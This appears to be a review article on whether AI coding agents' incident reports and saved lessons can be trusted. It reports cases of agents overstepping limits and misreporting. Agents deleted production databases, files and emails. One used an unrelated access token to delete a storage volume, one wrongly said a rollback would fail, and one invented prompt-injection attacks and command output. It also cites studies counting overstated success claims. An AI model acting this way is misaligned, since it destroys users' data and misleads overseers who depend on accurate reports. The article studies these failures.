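# Reliability of AI agents' self-written incident reports and lessons learned

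## What an agent's incident report claims

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a file editor. Agents write software, move data and run experiments, often for hours with nobody watching each step, and sometimes they break things. An agent that has broken something can write an incident report describing what it did, why that went wrong, and what it will do differently. Many agents can also save a lesson, which is a rule based on the failure, in a file that later sessions will load.

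A careful colleague would do much the same after a mistake. The value of an agent's report depends on what text is in the model's context when it writes the report, and on what record of the failure remains the next day.

### The loop, the log and the context window

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes that loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This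 cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user. Every turn in Codex ends with such a message, for which Bolin gives the example "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

The model generates its closing message the way it generates everything else, by continuing the text so far. Nothing in the basic agent loop compares the message with what the tools did. An agent may write "all tests pass" based on a test run three steps earlier, or without any test run to support it.

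The action log and the context window both matter for checking an agent's incident report. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, its coding agent, Claude Code, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. The harness, not the model, records the tool results, so the log can serve as evidence against the model's account. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, including input and output. In Claude Code it holds the conversation, the contents of opened files, command output and standing instructions.

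Early in a session, the log and the context window hold much the same material, but they differ more as the session gets longer. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction, and detailed instructions from early in the session may disappear. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, gives a hypothetical case in which an instruction never to call the production database directly survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest ways to save space. This is sensible for finishing the task, but it can make it harder for the agent to explain later why a step went wrong. Subagents, which work in their own windows, return only a condensed summary, so a main agent that reports on a subagent's mistake may be relying on a second-hand account.

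Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* states that the session "is not Claude's context window". The session is an append-only log of everything that happened, and the harness can fetch the events just before a given moment from it. An agent that rereads this log before writing an incident report has much better material than one that relies on what is left in its context window, though the two reports can look exactly alike.

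### What is left the next day

A model that has just apologised for a mistake has not learned anything in the ordinary sense. Developers freeze a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training sets, when they deploy it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains for general readers. What looks like memory is a separate store of text that the model can consult. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through linked assignments, puts the possible routes into one line:

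$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $s$ for whatever the harness keeps outside the model. The experience $e$ includes tool calls, their results and any feedback, and $U$ is the procedure that turns experience into an update. With frozen weights, $U$ outputs $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$, so a failure can change later sessions only by changing $s$. A developer may train a later model on records of the failure, but the agent that wrote the apology doesn't control that decision.

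For coding agents, $s$ consists largely of the text files that make up their persistent memory. Some are rule files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which people usually write and the harness supplies as standing instructions. Claude Code also keeps notes that the model writes for itself, including corrections from the user. In its documentation, Anthropic advises users to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. It also describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee that the model will comply. A developer who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides has to write an executable check, which Claude Code supports through scripts called hooks.

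A rule can also sit in memory and have no effect at all. Du writes an agent's choice of action as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $x_t$ the current input, $g_t$ the active goals and $M_t$ the memory. The model never receives $M_t$ itself. It receives $\mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t)$, the part that the reading step retrieves. In Claude Code, only the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index to the model's own notes, whichever limit comes first, load at the start of a session. The detailed notes behind the index stay closed until the model opens them.

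### A deleted folder

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free some disk space by clearing the compiled files out of a project. (The case is invented, though real ones resemble it.) The project has a folder called `output`, which holds compiled files, and another called `outputs`, which holds six months of sensor readings and has no backup. The agent deletes `outputs`. The developer notices and objects, and the agent writes:

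> I'm sorry. I deleted the `outputs` folder, and nothing else was affected. I confused it with `output` because the names are so similar. I've added a rule to CLAUDE.md to look inside a folder before deleting it. This won't happen again.

Apart from the apology, the report makes four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that certain events happened, that a particular cause produced them, that a particular rule is the right response, and that the agent will follow that rule from now on.

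The report's account of events can be checked against the action log, which records each command, its arguments and its output. That is enough to establish that the agent deleted `outputs`, and whether it edited CLAUDE.md or only wrote that it had. The claim "Nothing else was affected" is harder to check because someone has to review every command in the session. If one of those commands ran a script, the script may have deleted files that the log doesn't list, and the remaining evidence is then on the disk.

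The log is often not enough to establish the cause. Suppose it also shows that, eight steps before the deletion, the agent opened the project's README, where an outdated line lists `outputs` among the folders that are safe to delete. The agent may have confused similar names or followed the outdated README, and the log fits both explanations.

A counterfactual re-run can show whether the agent deleted the sensor data because of the stale README line or because it confused two folder names. Claude Code lets a user branch off from an earlier point in a saved session, so an investigator could restart the agent from just before it opened the README, in a copy of the project, with one thing changed. In one set of runs, the investigator corrects the README line and leaves the folder names alone. In another, the stale line stays, but the sensor folder is called `readings` everywhere, including in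 the README. Because model output varies, each version needs repeating, perhaps twenty times, along with the unchanged original for comparison. If the agent keeps deleting the sensor data under its new name, but mostly stops once the README is right, then confusion between the names did not cause the deletion. The same method can help locate the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success.

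Re-runs have practical limits. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them, but it cannot restore databases, deployments or other remote systems, so re-running an incident on a live service requires a replica. The log may also be gone. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, but this clean-up does not delete the model's saved notes. A stored lesson can therefore remain after the transcript needed to check its premise has been deleted.

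The rule has to address the cause of the failure. One way to check is to identify which step the rule would have interrupted, then re-run the task with the rule in place from the start. "Look inside a folder before deleting it" does fairly well, because the agent would have found dated sensor files instead of compiled code and might have stopped. "Never delete `outputs` in this project" would have prevented this incident but will probably prevent no other, since the data is already gone. "Be more careful with deletions" is too broad and doesn't specify any particular action. Anthropic advises writing instructions "concrete enough to verify".

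The promise that the failure won't happen again is a prediction, so no evidence for it can exist when the agent writes it. For the prediction to come true because of the rule, the harness has to load the rule in the later session, the model has to follow it when the occasion arises, and following it has to prevent the failure. Only later behaviour on occasions when the rule applies can test this. A month without a mistaken deletion means little if nobody asked the agent to delete anything. An investigator who doesn't want to wait could set up such occasions by giving fresh sessions a project with a misleading README and a folder worth keeping.

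### How the claims come apart

In the invented case, if the re-runs point to the README, the agent reported a false cause but still saved a useful rule. It could also have correctly reported that it trusted an outdated README, and then saved the rule against deleting `outputs`. That rule would be nearly worthless, because the next outdated line will be about some other folder.

Suppose sensor data disappears, and an agent writes a diagnosis and a new rule and predicts that the loss won't happen again. The developer corrects the README that same evening, which prevents further losses. The new rule never loads because the developer has moved it to a file that the harness ignores. The prediction comes true, but neither the diagnosis nor the rule had anything to do with it. A period without a repeat incident is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood what went wrong, and it may not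 even show that the agent remembers the rule.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for ordinary work reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. An agent can report an unfinished task accurately, and it can misdescribe work that succeeded. Readers of incident reports can also be tempted to trust the other claims after confirming one. The name of the deleted folder is the easiest claim to check and probably the one an agent is most likely to get right. A busy developer who confirms it may well accept the untested explanation that follows.

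### Who relies on these reports

Developers hand over a task, come back later and use the agent's report to decide what to accept and what to look into. Reading the whole session instead would take much more work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims.

Reviewers who see only an agent's reports miss a lot of information. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, giving it either the full record or only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. Its accuracy was 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with the instructions and reports. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, so the reports had left out information that was mostly available. These were routine progress reports,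 but an omission in one can keep people from noticing an incident, and incident reports are usually written only after someone notices.

Later agents are in a weaker position than any human reader to judge a lesson. A new session that loads "look inside a folder before deleting it" does not remember the incident. Unless somebody has kept the log and points the agent to it, the agent cannot tell whether the rule came from a sound diagnosis or a guess. Du warns that one bad write to memory can pollute the store for many steps, because what an agent stores shapes its later decisions, and those decisions shape what it stores next.

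The people who train and evaluate models also use the reports, sometimes without meaning to. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%) sampled from real coding sessions. They warn that an evaluator that credits claims of success without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work, and that training on its scores may reinforce the habit of making such claims. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments in which agents act. It learned to insert assurances of success into the tool results it predicted, and its scores from an AI judge rose while its accuracy did not. Incident reports are open to the same problem. A grader can easily see whether a report contains an apology, a plausible cause and a neat rule, but to check whether the cause is correct, it would have to read the log and probably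 re-run the task.

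## Cases in which agents explained their own failures

Five people have published what an agent wrote after a serious failure, in incidents between July 2025 and November 2026. Four of the agents had deleted data, and the fifth had invented a security incident. None of these accounts includes a complete action log, so readers have to check the agent's words against other public evidence, such as a posted command, a vendor's statement, or the later recovery of the data.

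### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a platform whose agent writes software from plain descriptions. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

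When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to running commands without permission and to panicking when its queries came back empty. "I destroyed months of work in seconds," it wrote. Tom's Hardware quotes it as having "panicked instead of thinking" and reports that it rated its conduct 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work.

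The deletion happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it on X and called it unacceptable. "Months of work" is more doubtful, because Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. (The agent may have meant the work of collecting the contacts.)

The agent's claim about the rollback was wrong, as the recovery of the data showed, though sources differ on who recovered it. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back, whereas the report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack also pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. That evidence is not conclusive, because the guide refers to the development environment and the lost data was in production.

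The computer scientist James Hendler, interviewed for *Would AI Lie to You?* in Communications of the ACM, uses "lie" only for intentional falsehoods and argues that AI systems have no intentions. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made the answer up or not known about the rollback. The distinction matters little to the database's owner, because anyone who believed the answer would have given up on recoverable data. *Would AI Lie to You?* reports that the agent denied the deletion, while Nolan describes an admission. Both may have happened at different points in the conversation.

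Agents' explanations mix three kinds of statement. Some are factual claims that can be checked, such as "Rollback won't work", which Lemkin could test by trying a rollback. Others are claims about an inner state, such as "I panicked". No action log can confirm these, and research on self-explanation gives reasons to doubt them. The third kind is promises about future behaviour, such as "I'll always ask first".

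A single sentence in an agent's explanation can combine claims that logs can verify with claims they can't. In Lemkin's case, a log could show whether his queries came back empty just before the deletion, but not whether the agent panicked. As a remedy, Replit's Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which should keep an agent working in development away from live data whether or not it panics.

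### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing dates the incident to April 24, 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the service, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

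Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted two rules, one against guessing and one against destructive git commands, and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given".

Again, there is no doubt that the deletion happened. Crane posted the command, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed for Railway that its systems received and executed it. The agent's confession is less reliable. The second rule covers git, the tool that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted a storage volume through Railway's API. The agent argued that the rule still applied because deleting a volume is "far worse than a force push". That is a sensible reading of the rule's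 purpose, but the deletion did not plainly breach its text, and two rules are not "every principle".

The reply, as Crane quotes it, also doesn't mention the token, which he had created to manage web domains without knowing it could delete volumes. Both he and Abdelwahab treat the token as central to what went wrong. Someone who read only the reply would learn that the agent had guessed, but not how it was able to act on the guess.

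The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised some caution because part of the story came from the chatbot. That part probably includes the motive. Crane writes that the agent deleted the volume to "fix" the credential problem, putting "fix" in quotation marks, and the agent's reply uses the word in the same way. Abdelwahab then repeats the motive in Railway's account, so two companies now give an explanation that may rest on a single self-report.

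Crane published neither his exact question nor the rest of the conversation. This matters because, as The Daily WTF noted, the right prompt can get a model to confess to something it did not do. The Daily WTF also suggests that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether it had.

In this case, people made the mistakes about recovery. Crane believed that his latest usable backup was three months old, and restored from it. But Railway kept offsite disaster backups, which its interface had stopped showing after the deletion, and the company later recovered everything. Another customer lost a volume on April 13, and an employee told them in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, that the same API call performs an "immediate, permanent deletion". That may have been true for that customer, but it is similar to what Replit's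 agent told Lemkin.

### A security incident that never happened, May 2026

Jeff Huber was building a hobby app with two agents. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the changes, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed them. His account, *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, begins with an ordinary mistake. Claude sent the command to merge a change in the same batch as the command to read Codex's verdict, and the verdict was to block the change. At 02:32 that night, Claude gave a specific explanation that anyone with the log could check: "I batched the merge with reading the verdict".

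Five minutes later it reported a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read.

| Time | What the agent wrote | What the session contained |
|---|---|---|
| 02:37 | In a draft for publication: an injection had appeared while it read a build guide, and it had checked the file and run nothing | No injection |
| 02:39 | It had invented the injection | A search for suspicious text found no match |
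| 02:51 | To Huber: an injection had appeared in a Codex audit file, and how did he want to proceed? | No injection |
| 02:53 | It had invented this too | A search of both audit files found no match |
| By 03:01 | In a handoff document: a command had returned a run of integers from 404 to past 1,000 | The command had returned an empty list |

Huber had asked for the handoff document so that a new session could take over, and had told the agent not to hallucinate in it. The agent caught the invented integers when it reread the document.

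The false reports looked careful. They named a file and gave the text of the supposed attack, and the first cited a check that the agent said it had run. The first version placed the attack in a build guide, but the second placed it in an audit file. Huber answered the 02:51 question in good faith and chose to investigate the injection before he thought to ask whether it had happened.

Even the agent's retraction at 02:53 claimed more than its search supported. The agent wrote that no such text existed in the audit files "or anywhere else this session", but it described searching only those two files. Although the retraction was probably right, a reader who had already believed one false claim that a check had been done would want to see the search output.

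Huber also discloses that the same agent extracted every quotation in his post from its own transcript and flagged one whose exact wording it couldn't verify. He can vouch for the exchanges from 02:51 on because he took part in them, but readers depend partly on the agent, whose reliability is in question, for the accuracy of the earlier ones.

No one has established the cause. The agent wrote that when a command returned nothing, its "instinct was to throw more commands at it". A reader could check the log for the extra commands, but not for the "instinct", which is another claim about an inner state. Huber suspects the long session, which the harness had compacted repeatedly, and an instruction manual full of warnings about injection, but he acknowledges that he can't see inside the model. Nobody seems to have re-run the session with a shorter manual or a fresh context.

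His lessons don't entirely fit his timeline either. He writes that asking for the command and its output exposed all three inventions, but by his account the agent found the first and the last by rereading its own drafts. Asking for evidence is still good advice.

### The deleted syllabus, November 2026

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude admitting it had deleted files, including his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and his constitutional law notes from 2023. Claude also reported that it had found one wrong reference, around pages 484 and 485, and hadn't finished the edits. It suggested restoring the files through Dropbox. The fullest account is *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan based on agency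 copy and Baude's post of November 5.

That suggestion was correct, and Baude recovered everything. Replit's agent had been wrong about recovery, and the wording of the two apologies doesn't show which agent to believe on that question.

Claude's explanation, quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, was "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". This doesn't identify a command, a misread path or a faulty tool, and it would fit almost any accidental deletion. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that neither the model nor the interface is public, so the failure could have come from a misread instruction, a bug in the file tools or overly broad permissions.

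An earlier case shows what a more useful explanation looks like. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. With the log in front of it, Claude pointed to this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The last item, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's entire home directory, so anyone who knows the command line can confirm how the files disappeared. Why the agent added it is still unexplained, but the diagnosis at least doesn't attribute it to carelessness or panic.

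### A broken instruction saved as a rule, February 2026

Only one of the five cases includes a report of a stored lesson, and the evidence that it was stored is weak. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an agent called OpenClaw managing her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Fortune (2026) confirms the incident, quoting Yue.

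Only smaller outlets mention the saved rule, and their accounts differ. 3DTested reports that the agent apologised and said it would add Yue's request as a permanent rule. Particle News, summarising her screenshots, reports that the agent added a rule to its memory requiring explicit approval for any bulk or external operation. Nobody has published the memory file, which would show whether the agent saved the rule.

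Yue said her large inbox triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the agent as ignoring her commands. If Yue is right, the agent no longer had her original instruction in its context when it began deleting emails, and its apology for violating that instruction doesn't identify the cause.

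The rule might still have been a good one. A harness that reloads persistent memory can restore an instruction that compaction removed from the chat, so the rule would address the cause Yue identified, even though the apology doesn't match her diagnosis. None of these accounts mentions a later check on the agent's behaviour, so the case doesn't show whether the rule worked.

### Selection, missing logs and missing comparisons

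Huber's case is well documented and is enough to show that an agent can withdraw an invented event and report it again twelve minutes later. The five cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

These stories spread because they were dramatic. Crane put the confession in his title, and Tom's Hardware based a headline on Claude's apology. An agent that deletes a temporary file, names the command and restores the file from a backup will rarely make the news, however accurate its report. Accurate explanations are therefore probably under-represented here, and so are false ones that nobody noticed, because a user who believes an invented explanation has no reason to post about it. These biases have opposite effects on the apparent rate of false explanations, and five cases are too few to tell which is stronger. Counts of false claims in ordinary coding sessions are a better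 guide to how often false explanations occur.

The missing logs matter most when readers try to establish why an agent failed. Readers can confirm that Lemkin's data was recovered without seeing his session log, but they can't reconstruct what was in the context window of Crane's agent when it sent the command, or which instruction Baude's agent was following when it deleted the syllabus.

These cases also lack a comparison group. People misdescribe failures too, as Crane's mistake about his backups and Huber's overstated lesson show, but nobody asked engineers to explain the same incidents from the same material. Testing Yue's rule would instead require comparing sessions with the rule in memory to sessions without it, on an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

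## The account of what was done, compared with the log

Unlike the five published failures, ordinary coding sessions have given researchers thousands of agent reports with their action logs, so they can count how often the two disagree. Many of the sessions come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a growing public collection from open-source developers who opted in to logging. It held 2 million tool calls by September 2026. Most of the reports are routine summaries of finished work, and an agent may report differently when asked to explain missing data.

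### Checking claims one at a time

A checker splits the report into claims that can each be true or false on their own, then searches the log for the action each one describes. The log may support a claim, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the claim is unsupported. The checker can also start from the log and count omissions, which are actions that no claim mentions.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. "I edited `config.py`" requires one logged edit to that file. "All tests pass" requires a clean test run after the last edit that could have broken something. "I did not touch the database" requires that no database action appear anywhere in the log.

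In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from *SWE-chat* reports. Of these, 62.7% described actions, 32.0% described outcomes and 5.3% described things the agent had not done. "Nothing else was affected" belongs to that last, small group, although after a deletion it may be the claim that the owner of the data most needs to check. Some of the claims they checked by hand show how the comparison works:

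| Claim in the report | What the log contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Text searches through the test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File edits and a status check, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands inspecting an automated build, but none creating a pull request | Unsupported |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, edits, a commit and a push | Supported |

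Most of the unsupported claims report an end state when the log doesn't show the step that would have produced it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that makes such gaps easier to see by linking each claim in a graph to the actions, files and checks behind it.

### What reports leave out

For a log $L$ and a report $R$, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

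$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \exists c \in R,\ \mathrm{match}(c) = a\}|}{|L|}$$

The corpus release had 5,851 sessions, of which 5,115 had both a usable report and a log. The average report omitted 90.6% of the logged actions, mentioning about one in eleven.

That sounds damning, but the formula guarantees most of it. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report can never account for more actions than it has claims:

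$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) \geq 1 - \frac{|R|}{|L|}$$

Each claim gets credit for at most one action, so "I renamed the function in all twelve files" could be accurate and still get credit for a single edit. With the median four claims and 59 actions, omission therefore cannot fall below $1 - 4/59 \approx 0.93$, however good the report is. The measured median was 0.949. The mean is below 0.93 because some sessions had short logs, and a brief report can cover a larger share of those.

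For a second measure, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action that the report implied. Compared with the logs, the lists had a mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.202. This measure has a similar problem, because a list of four actions, all correct, would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59. Omission is also a weak warning sign, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

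Xu and colleagues test whether a reader of the reports can answer specific questions about the work, which avoids the need to count actions. Readers given only the instructions and reports did far worse than readers with the full record, as described earlier. To find out how much of the difference was due to length, they had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at about the same total length. On the sessions used for this test, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Reports of about the same length could therefore have been more informative, though an agent whose harness has compacted its context may no longer have the full record.

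The reports often mentioned a fact but gave too little detail for a reader to use it. Two annotators examined 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. Facts mentioned in too little detail made up 55.4% of the gap between the reports and the full record by one annotator's labels, and 59.2% by the other's. Facts the reports never mentioned made up most of the rest.

One of the omitted events was a near miss. An agent working on pytest, a testing tool, wanted to compare test results with and without its own changes. It ran a command that backed up the changed files and reverted them, but the command crashed before any test ran. The agent restored its work from the backups and tried again. Its reports gave the eventual results and left out the crash. Nothing was lost, but a supervisor might want to know that the agent had reverted its own work in a command that then failed.

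Xu and colleagues also tested whether facts missing from the reports would change a supervisor's next instruction to the agent. A model played the supervisor and wrote the instruction twice, first from the reports alone and then with one extra fact. The instruction changed 71.8% of the time when the fact had been missing from the reports, and 52.5% of the time when readers could already get it from them. Averaged by task, the difference was 18.9 percentage points.

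The 52.5% figure suggests that adding almost any sentence changes the next instruction fairly often. Of seven instructions checked by hand, each written after a missing fact was restored, only one explicitly addressed that fact. Missing facts probably affect supervision, but this experiment doesn't show how much, or whether people would respond as the model did.

### Drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they act. An agent that reconstructs its work afterwards, instead of reading it off the log, might describe what it had planned to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by reducing the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated a repair index:

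$$C(R,X) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|}, \qquad \mathrm{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L)$$

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a function and run the tests. It reads two files and edits two files but never runs the tests. It then reports that it checked the settings, updated the function and ran the tests. All three reported steps appear in the plan, so $C(R,P) = 1$. Only two appear in the log, so $C(R,L) = 2/3$ and the repair index is 1/3.

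Across 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence, the share of the plan that the log does not contain in order:

$$\mathrm{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

The rank correlation between the two was 0.548. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon a plan, their reports drift back toward it.

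Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in order in the log. The report then shares at least as much with the log as with the plan, so the repair index cannot be positive. It can be positive in sessions with more divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove the effect. A better baseline would be the index that unrelated reports of the same length get by chance.

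The action types are also coarse. A text search and a test run both count as executing, so an agent that only searched the test files could claim to have run them without affecting the index.

After an incident, it is still worth checking whether the agent reported what it planned to do instead of what it did. An agent that planned to look inside a folder before deleting it might later report that it had looked when it hadn't. The evidence that agents tend to do this is weaker than the correlation suggests.

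### Models as judges of claims

Reading thousands of logs by hand is impractical, so researchers often ask a model whether a log supports a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. Their verdicts matched the model's on 56% of these. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.185, far too low to rely on the model's verdicts.

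The model's errors mostly favoured the agent. It marked 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat the model's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims across the corpus only as a lower bound.

Confident wording may explain some of this leniency. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages in simulated customer-service tasks with the final state of the database. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed to have done what the customer wanted. Advani then asked five models to tell these runs from real successes. No combination of model and prompt achieved an AUROC above 0.65 (guessing gets 0.5 and perfect discrimination gets 1), even when the model had the full task specification.

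The judges were more likely to rate a run as complete if the agent used wording that suggested it had finished, whether or not the task had succeeded. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models, so their scores are weak evidence of what a judge can do now. The tendency to credit confident language is still worth testing for in newer models.

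### Kinds of false claim

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed catalogue of agents' false claims in real sessions. It draws on 16,118 episodes, found in 20,574 sessions, in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of episodes fell, but the share involving inaccurate self-reporting grew.

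Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of these self-reporting annotations and kept the cases in which the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each disputed claim with the session's records and sorted 339 claims into four categories:

| Category | Claims | Example | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after 225 passing tests | The agent had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
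| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The number of pending to-do files had risen from 6 to 14 | There were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A named audio component was causing the silence | Nothing had isolated that component as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A pull request already contained a new fix | The agent wrote the fix more than an hour after the merge |

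(The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories.)

Many of these reports described real work. In the first example, the 225 tests did pass, but confirming that would not have shown a reviewer where the code had gone. In another session, an agent reported a production service as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check that had tested the previous version.

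### Faulty technical explanations

This category is the closest to the causal account in an incident report. Its two subtypes are causes that the agent presented as established without enough evidence (25 claims) and wrong rules about how a tool or piece of code behaves (17 claims).

The audio example belongs to the first subtype. A user's app played no sound. It passed its audio through several processing steps into a component that produces a stream for the player. A subagent suggested that this component might not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the main agent wrote that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data", and blamed it for the silence. The main agent presented the subagent's suggestion as fact, although it had run no test to determine whether the fault lay in this component or another.

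The agent then wrote a replacement, which compiled, but that showed only that the new code would build. Later, bypassing the whole processing chain brought the sound back. The original diagnosis may have been right, but the fault could have been anywhere in the chain.

The second subtype is easier to refute because one counterexample is enough. A user noticed that Fractor, a code-updating tool, had not printed its usual completion message. The agent explained that Fractor doesn't print the message during a dry run, a trial that changes no files. The user then showed output from a dry run that included the message. This disproved the agent's rule, but the missing message was still unexplained.

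Comparing a diagnosis with the log can show that it is overconfident without revealing the right one. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if it goes beyond the evidence, even when nobody has shown it to be false. They could not restore the original environments from the transcripts, so they could not rerun the audio case with one component changed.

If a report gives a plausible but untested cause, the developer may replace a working component and leave the faulty one in place, or save a rule about the wrong tool.

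### What admitted errors leave out

Yang and colleagues began with errors that agents had admitted, so they could be fairly sure that each disputed claim had a real problem. This choice also affects how often each category appears, because a false claim entered the collection only if a user noticed it and objected, and the agent then conceded.

A user can often refute "it works now" by running the program. A wrong diagnosis is harder to notice, especially if the fix happens to work, and an action the report never mentions gives the user nothing to challenge. Faulty explanations therefore probably make up more than 12.4% of all false claims. The data also contain no false claims that an agent went on defending.

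An agent's admission is also a self-report, and the retraction in Huber's session covered more than the agent had searched. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the disputed claims with the records. They left 56 claims uncategorised because the records were not enough to establish what had happened.

Their estimate that 37.24% of reports contain an unfaithful claim comes from a separate random sample of sessions, so it does not depend on admissions. They checked 435 reports against the preceding records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, and at least two in 100. They did not count a claim as unfaithful if they couldn't settle it from the records, so the true share may be higher. One author annotated the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two independent readings.

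### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of the work up to that point, picks out the report's claims, and returns a verdict on each with the relevant evidence. Their four categories guide what it looks for. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

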